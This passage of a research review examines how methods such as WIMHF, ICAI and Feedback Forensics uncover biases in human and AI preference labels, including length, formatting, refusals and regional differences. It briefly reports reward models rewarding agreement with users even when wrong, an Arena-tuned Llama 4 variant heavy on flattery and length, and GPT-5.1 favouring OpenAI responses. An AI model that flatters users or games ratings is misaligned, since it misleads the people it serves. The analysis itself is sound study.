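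WIMHF had 43 significant preferences out of 50 and ICAI had 28. When the researchers put both methods' preferences into one regression, 34 of WIMHF's and 21 of ICAI's remained significant, so each method had found something the other missed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, the methods tied at eight significant preferences each, and ICAI led by eight to four in the joint regression.

This comparison comes from the WIMHF paper, and its measure suits WIMHF because it favors preferences that don't overlap and that still matter once length is held constant. WIMHF ranks its features by their effect after adjusting for length, while ICAI adjusts for neither overlap nor length. The inputs also differed. For ICAI, a language model judged which response fitted each principle as written, whereas WIMHF's values came directly from the autoencoder. A WIMHF feature could therefore count as significant even if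 its description captured only part of it.

The content of the lists may be more informative than the count. On Chatbot Arena, none of ICAI's principles covered voters' preference for Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) or for unsafe responses over refusals. On Community Alignment, ICAI missed the sustainability pattern. It tended to find broad principles, such as answering the question directly and specifically. A developer looking for an unexpected bias would learn more from WIMHF's lists, although ICAI's principles are easier to give to an AI annotator as instructions.

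### Should the labels shape the features?

WIMHF's autoencoder is trained without the preference labels. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) criticises such methods because features that help to reconstruct an embedding may not be the ones that matter for preferences. It also objects that these methods usually give each feature the same weight for every prompt.

The obvious alternative is to learn the features from the labels. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, tested both approaches on 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The labels came from three AI annotators: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each method produced 32 features. Two of the methods first trained a neural network to predict the AI annotators' choices, then extracted features from its second-to-last layer.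 The ranges in the table cover the three AI annotators:

| Method | Features with a significant description | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on embedding differences | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on embedding differences, as in WIMHF | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, keeping the 32 most predictive of 128 features | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| PCA on a network trained on the labels | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
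| Sparse autoencoder on a network trained on the labels | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

Using the labels made the features much better at predicting choices but much harder to describe. For learning what annotators reward, 18 features with usable descriptions are more useful than a higher AUC. The result for WIMHF's design is close to the average of 19.6 that Movva and colleagues reported, although the tests differed. Wedgwood and colleagues checked descriptions on 100 pairs with high values, which should be easier to judge than random pairs.

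The gap in AUC shows how much WIMHF's features leave out. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on the embeddings in ways that a weighted sum can't express. That is likely, but only their neural networks had access to the prompts. They also describe a training/test split for the networks and one for the final regression, without saying whether the two are the same. If the splits differ, the networks were trained on some of the regression's test pairs, and the higher AUCs are inflated.

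### Naming the criteria before measuring them

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reverses WIMHF's order by naming the dimensions before finding them in the embeddings. A language model writes reasons for choosing each of two options and condenses those reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas. The model then compares many options on each dimension. A Bradley-Terry fit turns these comparisons into scores, and a regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best predicts the scores.

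Because each direction is named first, nobody has to guess afterwards what it means. Like ICAI, though, the method can find only dimensions that a language model proposes. For chatbot responses, the 15 dimensions covered 6% of the variation in the embeddings, which is 14% of the most that any 15 directions could cover. For films, wines and moral dilemmas, that share of the maximum was between 47 and 58%. The low coverage for chatbot responses is hard to interpret because Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated it from responses drawn at random, often to unrelated prompts. Much of the variation was probably in topic, which would cancel out in a comparison between two answers to the same prompt.

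In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 people, the named dimensions predicted new choices better than random directions did. The experiments didn't include chatbot responses, so it is unclear whether starting from named dimensions would find more in a preference dataset than WIMHF does.

### Questions with a right answer

Before training the autoencoders, Movva and colleagues removed conversations about questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. (Their appendix evidently misdescribes the filter as removing subjective conversations.) Wedgwood and colleagues used a similar filter. On such questions, annotators may choose mainly by correctness, which an embedding is unlikely to capture. For example, "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1923" have almost the same embedding, so the difference between their embeddings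 is close to zero even if the date decided the annotator's choice.

WIMHF's results therefore describe how annotators judge advice, opinions and creative writing, but not whether the same annotators reward correct code. The conversations that pass the filter can also still contain factual claims. For example, a travel recommendation can name a restaurant that has closed. If accurate responses also tend to give more concrete details, WIMHF will attribute some of the annotators' preference for accuracy to concrete details, as happened with length in the example of 100 pairs.

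A researcher could control for accuracy as well as length in the regression, but would first have to measure accuracy, which the AI annotator in Feedback Forensics did poorly.

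## What have these methods found in widely used datasets?

Results from all three methods can be expressed on one scale, WIMHF's change in win rate. A change of −30 points is equivalent to an accuracy of 35% in ICAI or a κ of −0.30 in Feedback Forensics, except that only WIMHF adjusts for length. WIMHF's term for relevance is "prevalence".

### Length and formatting

Findeis and colleagues tested principles that they suspected of being biases on about 13,000 pairs from three datasets, with GPT-4o mini as the AI annotator. The table paraphrases six of these principles and gives the effect of each in points, with relevance in brackets:

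| Select the response that… | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is too long | +4 (80%) | +14 (97%) | +15 (97%) |
| includes redundant material | −11 (7%) | −21 (13%) | −30 (3%) |
| uses a numbered list | +47 (12%) | +25 (46%) | +43 (18%) |
| takes a firm position with no nuance | +17 (11%) | +14 (11%) | −2 (31%) |
| puts neutrality ahead of information | 0 (2%) | −18 (10%) | +16 (46%) |
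| is too vague | −39 (16%) | −46 (10%) | −48 (23%) |

The first row probably reflects a preference for longer responses rather than for padding. GPT-4o mini applied the principle to 97% of pairs in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and one response can hardly have been too long in nearly all of them, so the model probably just picked the longer one. Annotators usually rejected the response that it marked as redundant, so they seem to have liked length but not repetition.

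Feedback Forensics finds larger effects for length, at +27 points on PRISM and +35 on MultiPref, with a relevance of about 95% on both. ICAI's figure for PRISM is only about +15. The two analyses used different AI annotators and different wording, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. PRISM has a 50-word limit, so its longer responses may have been only a sentence or two longer.

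Lists matter in fewer pairs, but annotators favour them more clearly. On PRISM, ICAI's result for numbered lists is +43 points with a relevance of 18%, and Findeis and colleagues got +46 points and 16% with Feedback Forensics. This agreement is reassuring because the ICAI analysis used GPT-4o mini to judge the pairs, while the Feedback Forensics analysis used Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, neither analysis adjusts for length, and answers with lists tend to be longer.

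Movva and colleagues adjusted for length and still found that Markdown formatting had an effect of +19 points on Chatbot Arena, with a prevalence of 45%. On Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of lists had an effect of −48 points in 16% of pairs, the largest effect in that dataset. Length therefore doesn't fully explain voters' preference for formatting.

They describe this preference as consistent across datasets, but that description fits PRISM less well. In PRISM, a feature for giving a single answer without lists or steps had a small positive effect (+5 points, 16% of pairs). PRISM's apparent preference for lists may therefore be due in large part to length. On HH-RLHF, none of the 24 features with a usable description mentions lists or headings, perhaps because the responses rarely contained them.

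Preferences also vary with the task. For Arena prompts about professional emails, Feedback Forensics reports a strength of +0.10 for conciseness and −0.03 for length. For songwriting prompts, it reports −0.12 for conciseness and +0.20 for length. A single length penalty for the whole dataset would overcorrect the votes on emails.

### Refusals and unsafe requests

On Chatbot Arena, Movva and colleagues found that refusing the user's request had the largest effect, at −31 points with a prevalence of 16%. They read the pairs where this feature was strongest and found that one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often supplied unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the response that did not refuse.

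The four published examples are all requests for fiction, including a sexual story and an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. Many people would object to a chatbot writing these, but they are not instructions for committing a crime. The effect alone doesn't show how dangerous the chosen responses were.

The −31 points probably understate how much voters dislike an outright refusal. An AI annotator found explicit refusals in only 8.8% of the Arena pairs, so the feature must also be active in many pairs without one. In a sample of 10,000 Arena conversations, Feedback Forensics reports a relevance of 7% for refusals and an effect of −75 points, which means the response that refused won about one pair in eight.

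Some votes for unsafe content are unrelated to refusals. Avoiding sexual or intimate roleplay had an effect of −14 points in 9% of pairs, and this effect did not change when Movva and colleagues removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

Other datasets give different results for similar properties:

| Dataset | Property of the response | Effect | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
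| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives practical advice on committing or concealing wrongdoing | −30 | 19% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | 15% |

(The Tulu 3 mixture is a collection of preference data for training an open language model.)

The HH-RLHF result also helps resolve the conflicting descriptions of that dataset's harmlessness labels. If the released labels marked the more harmful response as the winner, engaging with violent requests should have had a positive effect. The effect is fairly small for a dataset partly about avoiding harm, probably because it averages over two sets of instructions.

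Whether annotators prefer refusals depends as much on the requests as on the annotators. Feedback Forensics reports an effect of −33 points for refusals on PRISM (16% of pairs) but +18 on MultiPref (5%), which takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Annotators are more likely to prefer a refusal when the request warrants one. None of these figures separates justified refusals from unnecessary ones, so developers can't use them to measure how much annotators care about safety.

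### Confidence, uncertainty and neutrality

In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting had an effect of −14 points in 23% of pairs, and giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions had an effect of +7 points in 24%. On Reddit, giving a definitive answer had an effect of +8 points in 12% of pairs. The pattern seems reversed in PRISM, where asserting definitive opinions had an effect of −8 points in 22% of pairs.

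But PRISM's participants also disliked evasion. Expressing uncertainty instead of answering had an effect of −10 points (12% of pairs), and declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic had an effect of −14 points (20%). A neutral tone that avoided partisan language had an effect of +9 points (10%). Movva and colleagues conclude that participants wanted a response that engaged with the question and gave more than one side.

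People therefore disliked non-answers in all three datasets. Their preferences about firm opinions differed, and differences in the questions may explain much of this. PRISM participants were encouraged to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, where a balanced answer is often better, while Reddit users with practical problems usually want to know what to do. ICAI's results fit this explanation. Emphasising neutrality over information had an effect of +16 points on PRISM, where it was relevant to nearly half the pairs, and −18 on Chatbot Arena, where it was relevant to a tenth.

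Two of WIMHF's features for PRISM have nearly the same description but opposite effects. "Neutral, impersonal tone; avoids first-person opinions" had an effect of +5 points, while "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone" had an effect of −8. At least one of the descriptions must therefore leave out something that influenced the choices.

Findeis and colleagues also report that a bias towards assertive responses is notably common in political contexts, but their figures give this little support. The principle "lacks neutrality in political matters" matched annotators' preferences in 49.6% of relevant pairs on Chatbot Arena and 38.9% on PRISM, so annotators were about indifferent to such responses on Chatbot Arena and tended to reject them on PRISM. The principle matched preferences in 55.6% of relevant pairs on AlpacaEval, but there were only about nine such pairs.

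A reward model could learn the wrong rule from annotators' dislike of evasion. The HH-RLHF workers may have wanted an answer only where one was possible, but a model that learns to never express uncertainty will also fit their labels. Movva and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on HH-RLHF made models more overconfident.

Agreement with the user poses a similar risk on Chatbot Arena. In the Feedback Forensics sample, agreeing with the user had an effect of +31 points (11% of pairs), and agreeing "even if factually incorrect" had an effect of +29 (5%). On MultiPref, the effect of agreeing even if incorrect was −36, though this was based on only about 2% of pairs. These results need checking by hand because the AI annotator was poor at judging which response was factually correct.

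### What happens when developers mix datasets?

Each dataset has its own sparse autoencoder, so WIMHF's features don't match exactly from one dataset to another. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues wrote 12 general criteria and had GPT-5 mini judge 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets on those criteria. They left out any criterion that was relevant to less than 5% of a dataset's pairs.

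The same trait often affected preferences one way on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and the opposite way on HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasised harms helped on Reddit and hurt on Community Alignment. An informal, expressive tone helped strongly on Chatbot Arena but hurt on PRISM, where it had the largest effect of the 12 criteria.

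Feedback Forensics gives the same signs for casual language, with +20 points on Chatbot Arena (12% of pairs) and −30 on PRISM (17%). But in ICAI's results, Arena voters chose the response that "feels more casual and friendly" only 43.3% of the time. GPT-4o mini labeled that principle relevant to 61% of pairs, so it evidently applied a much looser standard and may often have picked the shorter or plainer response as the more casual one. A developer who relied on only one of these methods could misjudge what Arena voters like.

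Conflicts like these matter because developers commonly train on several datasets together. Suppose someone combines 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena with 1,000 from HH-RLHF and treats WIMHF's effects as simple win rates. Refusals win about 55 of the 160 relevant Arena pairs and about 51 of the 90 relevant HH-RLHF pairs, for a total of 106 of 250, or 42%. A reward model that learned only this average would mildly discourage refusals, matching neither the strong dislike of them in Arena nor the preference for them in HH-RLHF.

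A reward model also processes the prompt, so it might learn both rules. If it can recognise dangerous requests, it could reward refusing them and penalise other refusals, which is what most developers would want. It might instead learn to recognise each dataset's style, and its score for a refusal could then depend on whether a new prompt resembled one from Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF. The dataset a pair came from is another example of the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe.

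### Why similar instructions produced different findings

The annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start a conversation about values, but WIMHF found very different features in the two datasets. PRISM's features are mainly about whether and how a response engages with the question. Giving an informative answer instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgement had an effect of +44 points (23% of pairs), and answering only "yes" had an effect of −32 points (3% of pairs). Community Alignment's features are mainly about content, such as budget travel, spirituality or social justice.

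The difference probably comes from how each dataset obtained its responses. PRISM drew them independently from 21 language models, with settings that made the wording more random. Those models differed in tone and in how readily they discussed abortion or religion. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, so the responses varied in subject matter but much less in style.

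PRISM therefore provides little evidence about whether its participants preferred one set of values to another, and Community Alignment little about whether its annotators would tolerate a refusal. Formatting can also vary too little to reveal a preference. Feedback Forensics found that the two responses differed in their use of bold and italics in 60% of Arena pairs but only 2% of PRISM pairs, so PRISM's near-zero strength of 0.01 for that trait doesn't mean that its participants were indifferent to it.

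On Community Alignment, 29 of 31 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 7 of 22 on Chatbot Arena. This doesn't mean that Arena voters had fewer preferences, because Community Alignment is the largest dataset in the analysis, which makes small effects easier to detect, and its responses were deliberately varied in ways that people care about.

### Is the dislike of sustainability a bias?

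Movva and colleagues doubt that indifference to the environment explains the figures for sustainability on Community Alignment (−34 points, 13% of pairs), because 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. That is weak evidence on its own, since centrists vary a lot in their views on the environment.

The pairs themselves are more informative. Besides the website example, the researchers quote a request for stylish outfits for a formal event. The annotator chose a response about tuxedos over one that began by saying sustainability "should be at the forefront of fashion choices" and suggested renting or buying second-hand. A committed environmentalist might well have made the same choice.

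A third example is less clear. A user asks what is driving the growth of remote work. The chosen response names work-life balance, while the rejected response names environmental concerns and shorter commutes. The rejected response is on topic, though work-life balance is arguably a more convincing reason.

Other features support the idea that annotators were mostly rejecting themes that nobody had asked for. Responses lost 25 points by offering cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details (27% of pairs) and 10 by focusing on luxury (10%). They gained 19 points by not emphasising technology (11%) and 14 by avoiding an economic framing (7%). Annotators who disliked environmentalism for political reasons would have had no obvious reason to reject all of these themes too. One exception is that responses gained 17 points by promoting traditional, cautious choices (20%), but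 cautious advice may simply have been useful to many of the people asking.

So the annotators probably made reasonable judgements about relevance, and they don't need new instructions. But a reward model trained on the dataset could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability everywhere instead of only where they are off topic. Both rules fit the labels about equally well if few of the prompts concern the environment, but the broader rule would penalize relevant answers when a user asks how to reduce a household's carbon emissions.

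Movva and colleagues warn about this mistake but don't test whether a reward model makes it. A direct test would use questions where the environment clearly matters and compare the model's scores for answers that address it with its scores for answers that don't. If the answers that address the environment scored lower, the model would have a bias that its annotators may never have had.

### What do AI annotators prefer?

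MultiPref allows a direct comparison because GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same pairs as the people. Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 pairs and divided the human labels into two sets from subject experts and two from other workers:

| Strength of preference for responses that… | Experts | Other workers | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| are longer | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| have more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
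| use more bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| use more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 Turbo's labels favored the same features as the human labels, but more strongly. This difference is better established for formatting and formal language than for length. On length, GPT-4 Turbo was only 0.01 above the non-experts, and two sets of labels from the same kind of annotator could differ by 0.02.

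Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI annotators may follow simpler rules, which a list of traits captures more easily. Another possibility is that people make more careless mistakes. Random errors would pull the strength of every trait towards zero for human annotators, even if their underlying preferences were the same as the model's.

Wedgwood and colleagues compared newer models with people on their combined sample of three datasets. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human labels 68 to 71% of the time and with one another about 82% of the time. Using several AI annotators instead of one would therefore not remove the preferences they share.

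Some of these shared preferences concern content. All three models favoured responses focused on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over those focused on flexibility and embracing uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the opposite. The models also gave more weight than people did to emotions and empathy. Framing a situation as a matter of personal growth and resilience counted against a response for both the models and people, but by at least seven points less for people.

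The models were also stricter about safety. The effect of fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests was about six points lower with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. Claude was the only annotator, human or AI, to disfavour responses that took a personal stance without mentioning the limits of an AI. Some of Claude's disagreement with people came from a bias towards the second response, which it chose 61% of the time even though the order was random.

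GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Wedgwood and colleagues think safety explains part of this gap, because their feature for fulfilling harmful requests was active for the OpenAI response in about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 preferred it. That explanation works only if the OpenAI response refused the request, since GPT-5.1's stricter safety standard should have counted against a response that complied.

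Their results on Reddit are harder to accept. On about 10,400 pairs of comments about legal and academic questions, GPT-5.1's choices matched Reddit's votes only about 30% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. From this they report, for instance, that Reddit users favour lawsuits and surveillance technology more than GPT-5.1 does and prefer shorter, less formal comments about academic life.

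The paper doesn't explain the low agreement. GPT-5.1 may have different tastes from Reddit's users. But if the researchers accidentally reversed the human labels, true agreement would be about 70%, as on the other datasets. Until someone checks the labels, these contrasts are not a reliable basis for deciding whether an AI annotator is suitable for legal questions.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

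When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, Chatbot Arena was testing a different, experimental version. The site later published that version's responses. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and compared the two sets of responses with Feedback Forensics.

The largest differences were close to the scale's maximum. The Arena version had a strength of 0.97 for being longer, so it wrote the longer response almost every time. It scored 0.96 for bold and italics, 0.95 for enthusiasm, 0.92 for complimenting the user's question and 0.83 for casual language. It was less formal (−0.37) and followed the requested output format somewhat less strictly (−0.14).

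Arena votes from the previous summer favoured most of these traits, with a strength of 0.16 for length, 0.08 for bold and italics, and 0.02 or 0.03 each for enthusiasm, compliments and casual language. Length and formatting are therefore the traits most likely to have won votes for the Arena version, though the older votes came from pairs of responses that differed much less in style. Developers who downloaded Maverick because of its Arena ranking got a model that wrote shorter, plainer answers than the one people had voted for.

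## Do different groups of annotators apply different criteria?

Demographic skew changes a dataset's labels only if the over-represented group judges differently from everyone else. Suppose that when only one response contains a list, one group picks it 70% of the time and another group picks it 40% of the time. If the first group supplies 80% of the labels, lists win 64% of the time. With equal numbers from each group, they would win 55%. But if both groups picked lists 64% of the time, the mix of annotators wouldn't change the result. A researcher therefore needs to know who labelled the data and how each group would have labelled the same pairs.

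### Who labelled the data?

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants through Prolific, a company that finds paid research participants. They tried to match their UK and US samples to the census and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries, with quotas meant to represent each world region about equally. Of the 1,500 people who completed the survey, 1,396 then talked to the models. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, an average of just under six per person.

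Community Alignment's annotators come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and Zhang and colleagues balanced the sample in each country by age, gender and ethnicity. Annotators also reported their education and politics. According to *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), MultiPref has 227 annotators and is one of the few public preference datasets that identify individual annotators. An identifier shows which labels came from the same person, but not the person's age or where they live.

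Much less is known about the people who labeled the other datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters are anonymous volunteers, and Reddit's vote totals combine votes from unidentified readers. HH-RLHF's workers were mostly in the United States, but its public pairs don't record which worker chose which response. Researchers therefore can't use these labels to compare annotators by age or politics.

### PRISM's rankings by region

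To test whether groups differ, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models separately for each region. They used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of conversations about values, about something controversial, and about anything they liked. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants from the United States, Llama 2 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa.

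Some models moved almost as far depending on which kind of conversation the researchers counted. Claude 2 rose by up to six places, and Zephyr 7B fell by up to five. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores of the top ten models varied so much that no model was clearly ahead. Some of the regional shifts may therefore reflect which individuals happened to take part.

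In another experiment, Kirk and colleagues simulated a small panel choosing one model for everybody. They drew panels from the US sample, took the model each panel had rated highest, and calculated how much other people liked it. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by panels of 100 representative people. Panels of 100 white participants chose slightly better than representative panels for the population as a whole but worse for non-white participants, a loss that an average over everyone would not show.

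No choice would have pleased most people. Even the most popular model in the US sample was the participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others. (A model picked at random would be the favourite about 25% of the time.)

### ICAI's explanations for two regions

A ranking shows that a group likes a model, but not why. Findeis and colleagues used ICAI to look for reasons behind two of PRISM's regional results. They don't name the regions, though their descriptions match the results for Mistral 7B in Africa and Llama 2 7B in Asia.

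The data for the first group were 30 pairs in which a participant had preferred Mistral 7B to another model. The data for the second were 80 pairs in which a participant had rejected Llama 2 7B in favour of another model. GPT-4o wrote several constitutions for each set. The first group's often favoured concise responses, while the second group's varied more but often favoured more detailed descriptions. Each group's constitutions helped GPT-4o reproduce that group's choices, but not the other group's.

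The researchers tested the constitutions on the same pairs used to write them, because they had too few to set any aside. With so few pairs, useless principles easily pass ICAI's filter. One that was relevant to only three of the 30 pairs and unrelated to the choices would pass half the time.

The selection of pairs is a larger problem. Mistral 7B wrote every winning response in the first set, so a principle can match the votes just by describing how Mistral 7B writes. If its answers were usually shorter than those of other models, ICAI would find a preference for concise responses in any group's votes for it, even if the group was indifferent to length. Similarly, any consistent feature of Llama 2 7B's writing could appear as a reason for rejecting it in the second set.

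The constitutions' failure to transfer is also weak evidence of different tastes, because the two sets concern different models. A better test would compare all of each group's choices involving Mistral 7B, including those where Mistral 7B lost, with everyone else's. If the group valued concise responses more, it should also choose them more often when other models wrote them.

Findeis and colleagues present the constitutions as possible explanations and warn against reading too much into them. Several different constitutions can fit the same choices, and someone could pick the one that supports a stereotype or makes a group look bad. Their software displays a warning whenever it generates a constitution. The same caution applies to their constitutions for two Chatbot Arena visitors. They chose these visitors for their differing preferences, so the contrast doesn't show how much visitors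 usually differ.

### Age, ethnicity and politics

A much larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), found that age mattered more than ethnicity or politics. It introduced HUMAINE, a set of comparisons by 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots, and picked the better one on four qualities and overall.

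The researchers gave each of 28 chatbots a baseline score, then adjusted it for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Estimating all three adjustments together helps separate the effect of being young from that of, say, being a Democrat. They also reweighted the results to match the census, which corrects for an unbalanced mix of participants, but only on the characteristics they recorded.

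A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's chatbot Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. It came fifth among Americans aged 55 and over and tenth among Britons in that age group.

Some chatbots were bound to change rank by chance because many of the lower-ranked ones had nearly equal scores. But the 22 groups had similar numbers of comparisons (1,848 to 2,636), so chance should have affected the rankings by age, ethnicity and politics about equally. The larger shifts for age are therefore probably real.

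The comparisons don't show which criteria changed with age. Younger people may have liked Magistral's style or asked about subjects it handled well. The data contain even less evidence about differences over safety, because participants declared a tie in 65% of their judgements about trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues think that ordinary conversations seldom bring out these qualities.

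*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a larger set of HUMAINE votes to study differences by ethnicity and politics. It covers 15 chatbots, which form 105 possible pairs. The smallest ethnic group listed cast 1,392 votes, or about 13 per pair. If 55% of that group preferred one chatbot, a majority of 13 voters would still favour the other about 36% of the time. An apparent disagreement between groups over one pair could therefore easily be due to chance, especially if the two chatbots are about equally popular.

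### When groups see different pairs

In both PRISM and HUMAINE, participants wrote their own prompts, so groups may have judged different pairs. Suppose everyone prefers lists for practical questions and prose for personal ones. If 80% of one group's prompts are practical and only 20% of another's are, the first group will choose lists in 80% of its pairs and the second in 20%. The groups will appear to have opposite tastes, even though they would agree on every pair if they saw the same ones.

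Kirk and colleagues found that people's backgrounds affected what they asked about. They sorted 70% of PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether belonging to a group predicted the topic, controlling for the type of conversation. About 11% of these relationships were significant at a threshold that chance alone would pass 1% of the time. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did.

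The groups' prompts still overlapped a lot. For example, in one cluster of near-identical prompts asking whether God exists, seven participants were religious and seven were not. The researchers found that people's preferences differed even when their prompts were nearly the same, but participants could have been judging different responses, because PRISM picked the models at random.

To compare groups fairly, researchers need people from each group to label the same responses to the same prompts. Ferrara and colleagues identified the conditions that make this comparison possible for individual annotators. They give each annotator a number, θ, that measures how strongly that person favours responses with a given attribute, such as being long, beyond what their quality explains.

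The labels provably determine the difference between two annotators' values of θ if a chain of shared pairs connects the annotators and exactly one response in each of those pairs has the attribute. For example, A and C are connected if A and B both judged one pair, and B and C both judged another. If no chain connects two groups, one group may pick more long responses only because the long responses it saw were better.

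Even with a chain, the labels don't determine the average θ across annotators. If all annotators favour long responses, they may share a bias or the long responses may be better, and both explanations fit the labels equally well. We can use shared pairs to learn that one group likes length more than another, but not which group is right.

Ferrara and colleagues also simulated 60 annotators with known biases, including 20 who leaned the opposite way from the rest on one attribute. Four annotators judged each pair. The estimates for individual annotators correlated with the true values at 0.95 for one attribute and 0.98 for the other, whereas a single estimate for everyone predicted those 20 annotators' choices no better than chance. These results are a best case, because the simulated annotators followed the same formula that the researchers used to estimate their biases, and real people fit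 such a formula less closely.

In MultiPref, subject experts and other workers annotated the same response pairs, so differences between the two groups can't come from the choice of prompts. In the Feedback Forensics results described earlier, experts had a slightly weaker preference for longer responses. This comparison only covers expertise and doesn't show whether age or nationality matters.

### How many judgements are enough?

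Suppose two groups differ by ten percentage points in how often they favour a property. Researchers need about 400 relevant judgements from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. WIMHF's sustainability feature is active in only 13% of Community Alignment's pairs, so researchers would need about 3,000 judgements per group to get 400 relevant ones. Testing all 32 features at once requires a stricter threshold, which roughly doubles that number.

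Community Alignment's shared prompts, with ten or more annotators each, give at least 25,820 judgements. That is enough to compare two large groups on a fairly common feature, but too few for small groups, such as older women in one country. Researchers also need many different people in each group, because 3,000 judgements from ten people mostly describe those individuals rather than the group.

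Zhang and colleagues used a shared set of responses in a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. They wrote or selected responses to 60 everyday prompts to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and had them professionally translated. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and picked the best of four responses to each.

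The researchers scored each person on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from economic and physical security to self-expression. Scores clustered around the middle, but in every country a substantial share of people leaned towards each of the four combinations of values. A country's average would therefore have described many of its people poorly.

Part of this spread is due to chance. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two scales, each score came from only about seven choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who chose at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses would typically score about 0.15 from the middle. So some people who appear to have distinct values may have had no consistent preference.

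### Differences between individuals

With enough labels from each person, researchers can separate consistent differences from chance. Movva and colleagues did this for Community Alignment, the only one of their seven datasets with enough annotations per person. They gave each annotator a separate slope for each WIMHF feature:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + β_{j,a} · z_j + γ · ℓ_Δ), where β_{j,a} ~ N(β_j, τ_j²)

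This is the regression that WIMHF uses to find expressed preferences, with ℓ_Δ as the difference in length. The slope β_{j,a} is how strongly annotator a favours feature j. The second part of the formula treats these slopes as draws from a bell curve with mean β_j and standard deviation τ_j. If τ_j is zero, all annotators have the same preference about feature j, and a larger τ_j means they are more divided. The approach follows *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), a study of how annotators' beliefs and identities affect their labelling of toxic language.

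To fit the model, the researchers first ran a separate regression for each annotator, which gave a slope and its margin of error. They then estimated how much the slopes varied beyond what those margins would explain. Without this second step, annotators with few labels would seem to have unusual tastes only because their slopes were imprecise.

The table lists the features on which annotators were most divided. Movva and colleagues report the 18% in the last column, and the other shares follow from the same bell-curve assumption:

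| Property of the response | Mean slope β | Spread τ | Share with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafts text in prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Gives practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasises sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

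Paragraphs are unpopular overall, but annotators disagree about them far more than about any other feature on the list. For an annotator with the average slope, scoring one standard deviation higher on this feature lowers a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 41%. The chance is about 51% for an annotator whose slope is one τ above the average and about 31% for one whose slope is one τ below.

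The ranking of features by how much they divide annotators seems fairly stable. When the researchers split the annotators into two halves and estimated τ separately in each, the two rankings of 31 features had a correlation of 0.77. That check used only annotators with at least 200 annotations, who may differ from those with fewer.

The 18% is less certain because it depends on the assumption that annotators' preferences follow a bell curve. If most annotators mildly prefer lists and a small group strongly prefers paragraphs, the true share could be quite different. Annotators also wrote their own opening prompts, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from what they asked for. Someone who mostly plans trips has more use for lists than someone who asks about grief. Repeating the analysis on the shared prompts would show how much of the disagreement remains.

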